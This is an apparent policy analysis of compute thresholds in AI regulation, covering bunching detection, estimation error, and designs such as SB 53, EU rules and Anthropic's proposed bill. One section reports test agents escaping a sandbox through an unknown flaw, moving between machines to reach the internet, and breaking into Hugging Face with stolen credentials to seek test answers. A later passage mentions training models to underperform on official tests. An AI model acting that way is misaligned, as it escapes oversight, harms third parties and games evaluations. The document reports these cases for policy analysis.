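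The table applies the one-developer model to this example. The last column assumes that nine in ten estimates are within a factor of three of the true value.

| F/K | Models moved to the line | Average count in the band, exact figures | Chance of finding seven or more, exact figures | Average count in the band, uncertain figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 2.9 | 3% | 2.9 |
| 0.5% (middle American case) | 1.3 | 4.2 | 13% | 2.9 |
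| 1% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 19% | 2.9 |
| 5% (middle European case) | 3.7 | 6.6 | 50% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 8.0 | 69% | 3.0 |
| 100% | 13.0 | 15.9 | Over 99% | 3.5 |

Even with exact figures, a researcher would need about 70 models per order of magnitude to have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the middle European case, and about 400 for the American one. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies only 54 models between 10^26 and 10^27 by the end of 2028.

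In the middle European case, testing for a gap above the threshold as well as a spike below it would raise the chance of detecting bunching from 50 to 79 percent. The band from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^25 would be empty. It is as wide on a log scale as the band below the threshold, so without a law a model would be equally likely to fall in either. Five models below and none above would then happen by chance only one time in 32.

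The published figures lean slightly the other way, with two models just below the European threshold and five just above it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 45 percent of the time.

### What errors in the estimates do to a spike

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how certain the figures in its database are. A "confident" estimate has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of ten, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25, is speculative, so its range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 includes both thresholds. These categories are broad, and the researchers sometimes have a narrower range in mind, as they did for Claude Opus 4.

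A single assumption can move a model's estimated compute across the threshold. When a developer does not report what share of peak speed its chips achieved, Epoch AI assumes a share based on comparable models, which typically achieve 30 to 50 percent. If a researcher assumes 40 percent and calculates exactly 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

If five developers stop exactly at 10^25 and all the estimates are "confident" ones, about half of the five models will appear to be above the line. Only 13 percent, or fewer than one of the five on average, will appear between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. The law also removes models from just above the line, some of which estimation errors would have placed in that same band. This loss nearly offsets the gain, so the average count in the band rises by less than 0.1. If the estimates were accurate to within a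 factor of two, it would rise by about 0.2.

Estimates based on benchmark scores are biased as well as imprecise. They indicate how much compute a typical developer would have needed to achieve the same scores. If a company stops at the threshold and makes up for it with better data, the estimate for its model will be above the threshold. The more successfully developers substitute for compute, the less likely these estimates are to reveal bunching.

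Informed people can also differ widely on the size of the leading models. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks put them at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic announced that most of its models from that year were below a tenth of that.

### Round numbers can create a false spike

Both thresholds are powers of ten, which people also tend to choose when they round. If every developer rounded its total to one significant digit, any run between 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 would be reported as 10^25. With 30 models per order of magnitude, six would appear exactly at the threshold even without a law, which is more than a crossing cost of 10 percent would move there.

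Inflection-2, which its developer described as using roughly 10^25 FLOP, may be a real case of this. Researchers also tend to fill in missing inputs with round numbers, such as 10,000 chips or 100 days, and these can multiply to a round total.

Kleven and Waseem dealt with the same problem in Pakistan by measuring how strongly taxpayers favored round incomes where the tax did not jump. The equivalent here would be to look for a cluster at 10^24, which is just as round as 10^25 but is not an American or European threshold. If the cluster at 10^25 were no larger than the one at 10^24, rounding alone could explain it.

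### The baseline keeps moving

Training compute grows several-fold a year, so the number of models near a fixed compute threshold changes quickly even without a reporting law. The number of people near a fixed income in Pakistan changes little from one year to the next, because incomes there grow slowly.

Suppose the largest training run in one year is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and smaller runs are evenly spread on a log scale. Because compute estimates are poor, a researcher compares wide bands on either side of a 10^25 FLOP threshold, each covering a factor of three. With 30 models per order of magnitude, the band below the threshold contains about 14 models and the band above contains nine, because nobody has yet trained a model above 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This looks like mild bunching below the threshold. If the largest run is five times bigger a year later, both bands contain about 14. Comparing the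 two years would make it look as if a law passed in between had encouraged developers to cross the threshold.

Narrow bands avoid most of this problem, but they need accurate figures. In the same example, bands covering a factor of 1.25 would be equally full in both years.

Forecasts are also too imprecise to serve as the missing baseline. Kumar and Manning's 90 percent range for the number of models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 was 18 to 27. In the middle European case, the law would have led developers to shrink only one in eight runs between 10^25 and 10^26, or about three out of 23, which is well within the forecast's uncertainty. Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios for the number of models above 10^26 by 2027 differ by a factor of eight.

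### Comparisons that could identify bunching

With accurate figures, the most useful comparison would be between run sizes before and after a change in the rules. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Both changes make crossing 10^26 more expensive for large developers without moving the threshold, so any spike there should grow. Growth in run sizes would not by itself create a cluster at that exact number.

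Moving the threshold would be a stronger test. If American lawmakers lowered it to 10^25, developers would no longer have a legal reason to stop just below 10^26. A spike there should disappear if the law caused it and remain if rounding did. Pakistan's turnover tax provided this kind of evidence when its threshold moved and companies bunched at the new one instead.

A researcher can run the same test at thresholds with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10^25. If many of these showed equally large spikes, that would mean the method produces false alarms. The published figures show nothing unusual at 3 × 10^25, with five models between 2 and 3 × 10^25 and five between 3 and 5 × 10^25. But showing that the legal threshold stands out at the 5 percent level would require about 20 comparison thresholds. If the bands on each side cover a factor of 1.25 and do not overlap, 20 pairs span almost four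 orders of magnitude. Most of the comparison thresholds would therefore have to be among much smaller models, which may follow a different pattern.

We could also compare developers who have to obey a law with ones who do not. Companies that sell their models in Europe should bunch at 10^25, and companies that sell only in China or Saudi Arabia should not. In America, developers with more than $500 million in revenue should bunch more at 10^26 than smaller ones. This comparison removes the effects of anything that influences both groups equally, including rounding. But the groups differ in other ways. Chinese developers have had trouble buying advanced chips, and few companies with less than $500 million in revenue can spend $200 million on one run.

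Dividing the models into groups also leaves fewer in each. If the European law covers only half of the 30 models, the chance of detecting the middle case in the band below the line falls from 50 to 24 percent, even with exact figures.

### Why are most of the 2026 Claude models below 10^26?

A training run counts as avoidance only if the developer would otherwise have made it larger. A model may also be below the threshold because its developer had no use for a larger one or could not afford it. Under the middle estimate of F, the American threshold would affect only runs that developers would otherwise have made between 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP is therefore weak evidence of avoidance, and several other explanations fit it better.

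Anthropic's Sam McCandlish credited better algorithms with many of the recent gains. There are also signs of rapid progress at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models using log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. More compute also lowers log-perplexity, so better algorithms may be only part of the reason. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that new training methods made each operation about three times as effective in 2026. If so, 10^26 operations now achieve what used to take 3 × 10^26.

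Better algorithms explain how a model with modest training compute can be so capable, but not why Anthropic did not use the same methods in a larger run. It may have done so with its best models. Anthropic attributes the jump in capability of its Mythos model to human research, but *Over eight months of progress in two* says the company probably also used more training compute.

Serving costs give the developer a more direct reason to keep a model small, because it pays for every parameter in use each time the model processes a token. Nesov previously guessed that the Opus 4 models used 650 billion parameters per token and trained on 120 tokens for each of those parameters, which comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the standard formula. Since the disclosure, Nesov has lowered the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model would need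 31 percent fewer operations to answer the same question.

Nesov chose the new numbers to fit both Anthropic's statement and its prices, so they do not confirm the explanation. They do show that an ordinary decision about model size could put a run 27 percent below the threshold. Anthropic also sells smaller models than Opus, such as Sonnet, which would help explain why most releases are below the threshold, some of them far below.

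Reinforcement learning may have reduced the need for larger pre-training runs. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift to reinforcement learning during a period of little progress in scaling up pre-training. The one exception it mentions is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI scaled up a further tenfold and later retired. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but that GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149.

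This fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which SemiAnalysis lists among the companies that still gained a lot from larger pre-training runs. Switching to reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the American threshold either, because SB 53 counts that compute toward the total. Anthropic's figure reportedly includes both pre-training and reinforcement learning, so their total must have stayed below 10^26.

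Avoidance is the least convincing explanation. A message from Anthropic quoted by Willison (2025) shows that the company had a model well below 10^26 in early 2025, months before California passed SB 53. If Mythos or Fable is above the line, as Nesov thinks, Anthropic already has to maintain a safety framework, and keeping another model below 10^26 would spare it little more than a transparency report. According to IT之家, Anthropic has also recommended since June 2026 that the line for large developers be lowered to 10^25, which McCandlish thinks could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. It would be odd for a company to support such a rule while trimming its own runs to escape the existing one, even if it wanted to burden its rivals.

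McCandlish also described some of the models as using considerably less than 10^26, but a developer avoiding the line would stop closer to it. If it could predict the official count to within 10 percent, it would aim about 9 percent below the line, and even with an uncertainty of 30 percent it could safely use about 7.7 × 10^25. In the one-developer model, with K at $200 million, a developer that wanted a run of 1.1 × 10^26 but trained with 5 × 10^25 would lose about $53 million to save a crossing cost of $1 million.

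McCandlish gave no compute totals for individual models, so developers could still have cut the compute used for a few of them to stay under the threshold.

### Records that would settle the question

The evidence that could settle this is in government files and company records. Erben and colleagues based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, because DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods and compute. Three kinds of record would be especially useful:

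- **Declared compute.** The European Commission receives a figure when a provider notifies it that a model will exceed 10^25, but any spike would be among models whose providers had no duty to notify. The AI Office would have to request those figures from the technical documentation that most providers keep. SB 53 does not require a compute total in its transparency reports, so California may have no figures on either side of its line.
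- **Plans made before training.** A plan for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that shrank to 9.8 × 10^24 after a meeting with lawyers would be direct evidence of avoidance. The earliest drafts are the most informative, because a developer that knows the law may plan around it from the start.
- **Internal compute logs.** These show how many chips ran and for how long. If a company declared 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and its logs show the same, the run really was that size. If the logs show 1.15 × 10^25, someone would have to go through the extra operations and decide whether the company was entitled to leave them out.

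A regulator could use a single company's plans and logs to check whether the company had cut a training run because of the reporting threshold, and by how much. It would not need data on hundreds of models.

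## Where should the line be, and who should have to obey it?

The American threshold is 10^26 FLOP. In 2026, Anthropic asked Congress for a lower one, and California officials recommended safety standards that would apply to every AI company. Either change would affect which developers have duties and could affect how many have a reason to cut back a training run.

### The dispute over 10^25

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation that would cover only developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no duties, however much compute it used to train its models.

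The duties are heavier than California's. A developer would publish a risk report every six months and certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework. It would also give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models and its unredacted reports, and the evaluator would publish a review. According to IT之家's report on his December statement, Sam McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10^25 could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

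A draft bill leaked in October, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that it represents the June proposals (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes 37 pages of unfinished text with the same compute threshold and a $500 million revenue test. But the draft has two tiers of developer, and anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10^25 is a "frontier developer" whatever their revenue.

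David Sacks, the former White House adviser, wrote on X on October 17 that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, he added that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the leading models' compute, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms, according to EconoTimes.

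Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), a Chinese analysis, makes a similar argument to Sacks's. It counts only five companies that meet both conditions of the June framework: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. It argues that they can adapt to the rules most cheaply, while a newcomer would need a safety team, outside evaluators and a reporting system as soon as it met both conditions. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED thought a few might, because developing a competitive model now takes billions of dollars.

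The objection about small developers is weak against the June framework. Even if the duties cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million from AI, and 0.5 percent of the research budget for a company that qualifies by spending $1 billion on research.

The objection is stronger against the leaked draft, partly because the draft counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with 1 percent of the compute that Meta used, which would cost roughly $760,000. If Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP count toward the start-up's total, the start-up becomes a frontier developer. Many small companies fine-tune open models, so Sacks's remark about Silicon Valley would then be only a mild exaggeration. Congress could prevent this with something like the European one-third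 rule for modified models. How much the lower tier matters also depends on its duties, which in California come to little more than a web page and incident reports.

Some safety advocates think the draft requires too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If Bullock is right, complying with the bill would cost much less than Sacks fears.

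Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. Under liability, a developer's expected cost rises with the harm its model is likely to do, so there is no threshold and no notch. But people can usually sue only after the harm has happened, and liability gives the government little information before then.

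The two sides also disagree about where the frontier is. Sacks may be right that the largest models use about 10^27 FLOP. But Anthropic says it advanced the frontier with some models below 10^26. If it did, the American threshold misses some of the models lawmakers most wanted to cover.

### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 showed another way a dangerous event can fall outside the law. On July 16, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI had built them on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

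OpenAI was testing how good the models were at hacking. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct access to the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that could fetch software from outside, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test.

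State officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. The law's definition of a reportable incident alone excluded the breach, whatever the size of the models. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the New York and Illinois laws use the same list. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody, and the known damage was small.

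The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The behavior counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think that point is arguable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, not to make the models attack a real company. They consider the increased catastrophic risk requirement the hardest to meet, and conclude that the law arguably did not require a report.

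The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle. The fourth category applies only to a "frontier model", meaning one above 10^26, and neither Arnold and Llerena nor KQED gives a compute figure for the two models. If both were below 10^26, the breach was outside the category for this reason too, but a lower threshold alone would not have brought it in.

Anthropic's June framework would probably have left it out too. Its definition is wider than California's in one respect, since it includes the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the clause on deception is nearly the same as California's. The leaked draft may cover it, because Hashim says the draft has provisions on containment failures.

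Widening the definition would add little to the cost of crossing the threshold. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary of each incident, so reporting a few more incidents might take a large company some hours of work. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking companies to report anything unexpected that shows advanced hacking or biological capabilities, or a security failure. They also warn that if a risk assessment triggers the duty to report, a company has a reason to assess its models less carefully, so they recommend minimum standards for the assessments.

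### What California recommended in November

After the breach, OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Governor Newsom ordered a review on September 18, and the state published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, two months later.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the recommendations, which include wider incident reporting to address the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Under them, the state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor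 without human input.

Independent testing would raise the cost of crossing the threshold. If it raised the total at 10^26 from $1 million to $10 million, developers would cut back runs planned at up to 33 percent above the threshold, instead of up to 10 percent. The power over recursive self-improvement could produce a cap that no company could pay to exceed. Baseline standards for everyone would have no threshold, so nobody could avoid them by training a smaller model, but the smallest companies would have to meet them too.

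None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that California bills usually take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent or the state uses a faster route such as the budget.

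### Moving the line

The table compares designs using the earlier working figures: crossing costs $1 million in total, and computation costs $20 million for every 10^25 FLOP.

| Design | Reason to stop short | Developers covered | Certainty before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 10^26 | For runs up to 10% above the line | Few | High |
| Fixed line at 10^25 | Up to 33% above | More, and growing | High |
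| Line that rises with the largest models | Shrinks as the line rises | Roughly stable | High with a published schedule, lower if an agency decides |
| Four equal steps from 10^25 | Up to 16% above the first step, less above the others | More, but fewer with full duties | High |
| Revenue or research spending only | None for a single run | Large companies | High, except for companies near the limit |
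| Capability test only | None based on compute | Depends on the test | Low |

Lowering the threshold widens the range of runs that developers would cut back, because the same duties are a larger share of a smaller run's cost. A lower threshold also covers more developers. By mid-2025, only two companies had produced models with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP, while at least ten had produced models at or above 10^25.

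The 33 percent applies to a developer deciding whether to cross the threshold for the first time. Under Anthropic's framework, a company that is already covered has to publish a system card for a new model only if the model is materially more capable than its earlier ones in one of the risk categories, or has materially weaker safeguards. For Google or OpenAI, another ordinary model above 10^25 would add almost no cost. Given the revenue and spending conditions, the companies most likely to deliberately stay below the threshold are large ones that have never crossed it, and there are few of them.

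A rising threshold has the opposite effect on the notch. Suppose the threshold quadruples from 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 in a year while computation becomes 30 percent cheaper. A training run at the threshold would then cost $56 million, and developers would cut back only runs that exceed the threshold by up to 20 percent. If the threshold keeps pace with the largest models, it will cover roughly the same number of companies.

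A scheduled increase gives developers a reason to wait. A company with a training run slightly above the current threshold could escape the duties by releasing the model after the threshold rises. In the earlier European example, a month's delay cost $3.3 million, so waiting more than about nine days would cost more than the $1 million charge it avoided. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by applying the threshold in force when training began.

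How certain developers can be about the threshold depends on who can change it. If a schedule is written into law, they know the threshold years ahead. Anthropic instead proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, which is more flexible but harder to plan around. California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, the vetoed SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset its compute thresholds. It also would have covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. With a threshold in dollars, cheaper chips don't make the duties heavier relative to the cost of the run, because a run at the threshold always costs the same.

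It is not obvious that the threshold should rise. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from late 2024, suggests testing each new generation of unusually large models and raising the threshold if they prove harmless. This makes sense if new dangers appear first in the largest models. But Anthropic expects that dangerous models may take less compute to train over time. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, also includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk.

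The threshold would have to fall to keep covering the same capability as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A run at that lower threshold would cost $25 million at today's prices, and developers would cut back runs planned at up to 30 percent above it. Lowering the threshold would make it follow the danger more closely but distort more training decisions.

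### Adding duties in steps

Lawmakers could also spread the duties over several thresholds. Suppose they divide the $1 million into four parts of $250,000, which apply at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers would then cut back planned runs that exceed the first threshold by up to 16 percent, the second by up to 11 percent, the third by up to 8 percent and the last by up to 6 percent.

Together, these ranges are wider than the single one they replace. If preferred run sizes are evenly spread on a log scale, developers would shrink about one in six runs between 10^25 and 10^26, compared with one in eight when all the duties begin at 10^25. But no developer would give up more than 14 percent of its planned compute, compared with 25 percent before. The total compute given up would be about the same, because some of the cuts now come from much larger runs.

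Matching each duty to the size of the run works better. If notification and basic reporting cost $100,000 and began at 10^25, and testing and audits cost $900,000 and began at 10^26, the affected range would extend about 10 percent above each line. Developers would shrink only about one in 24 runs between 10^25 and 10^26. More developers would have some duties than under a single line at 10^26, and they would have two lines to watch instead of one, but they would know both in advance. The weakness is that nobody would have to test models between the two lines, though regulators would know about them.

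### Testing the company instead of the model

Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that regulation of frontier AI should focus on companies instead of individual models. Duties could begin, for example, when a company spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute.

Suppose a company expects $503 million in revenue and wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If only a compute threshold applies, the company can avoid a $1 million charge by stopping at 10^25 FLOP. It does so because the smaller run loses it only about $376,000 in value, after the savings on compute. If only a revenue threshold of $500 million applies, shrinking the run would not avoid the charge, so the company trains the model it wanted.

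The company now has a reason to keep its revenue down. If it makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, turning away $3 million of sales costs it $600,000, less than the $1 million it would pay for crossing the limit. If its sales would exceed the limit by more than $5 million, it would do better to cross and pay. That $5 million is only 1 percent of its revenue, so the new notch affects a much narrower range than the old one. A growing company would also gain only a year or so by holding back.

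Some ways of staying under the limit would cost even less. The company could delay invoices until January. It could also sell through another firm in the same group, although SB 53 blocks this by counting affiliates' revenue. A company slightly over a limit on research spending could relabel some of that spending as ordinary operating costs; some Chinese firms did the reverse to qualify for a tax cut. *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, also measures company size by staff numbers, with a limit of 500 people working on AI. That could give companies the same reason to under-report staff that French firms have at 50 employees.

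Companies can usually predict whether they will be covered. Because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, a company knows by early January whether it has the heavier duties. Anthropic's "AI-derived revenue" is less clear, because a search company that uses AI to choose advertisements could attribute almost all of its revenue to AI or very little.

A test based only on company size would also cover businesses that have never trained a large model, and it would miss a small developer with an unusually dangerous one. SB 53 and Anthropic's framework deal with the first problem by also keeping a compute threshold. This restores a reason to shrink a training run, but only for companies above the size limit. A company with $503 million in revenue could then escape by getting its revenue under the limit or by trimming the run, and trimming the run would be cheaper.

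### Testing what the model can do

A capability test would measure the danger more directly than compute does. Training with slightly less compute would let a developer avoid the duties only if it also made the model worse at the dangerous tasks. A developer might remove virology papers from the training data, which would reduce the risk. It might also train the model to do badly on the official test while keeping the ability, which would change only the reported result.

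The number of developers covered would depend on the test, and developers would find it hard to predict whether it covered them. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes an early version of the bill that covered smaller models if their developers expected them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have had to estimate the performance of a model that did not exist yet, and two honest developers could have reached different answers.

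Better tests may come, but lawmakers do not have them yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's June 2026 federal proposal gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure models or define thresholds. Anthropic's framework mentions a capability threshold only as a possibility for later.

### The case for keeping a compute line

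A compute threshold is useful even if compute is a crude measure of danger, because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. Transformer argues that the obvious alternatives, such as a model's number of users or its demonstrated impact, are less closely related to its capabilities, and that many can be measured only after release. By then a dangerous model may already have done harm.

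The strongest reason to keep the threshold is that it spares small developers. If every new model needed a dangerous-capability test, companies would have to run thousands of tests on models that almost certainly pose no such danger. By the earlier European estimates, internal and outside evaluations cost about $700,000. That is 3.5 percent of the cost of a $20 million training run, but 70 percent for a $1 million run. California's plan for baseline standards would create the same problem if the state required these tests of every AI company.

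Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED. Transformer suggests using compute only to decide which models to test, and basing any restrictions on the results. The developer of a harmless model that crossed the line would then pay only for the test. With the line at 10^25, the affected range would extend 28 percent above it instead of 33 percent. A separate power to designate smaller models, like the European Commission's, could catch some of the dangerous ones that the threshold misses.

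Adding a company test, as California and Anthropic do, exempts small developers even if they train large models. This matters more as computation becomes cheaper, because more small developers can afford to train above a fixed threshold. But the test can also exempt well-funded companies with little revenue. Under Anthropic's framework, a laboratory with no revenue and a research budget of $900 million could spend $200 million of it on a 10^26 FLOP run and have no duties.
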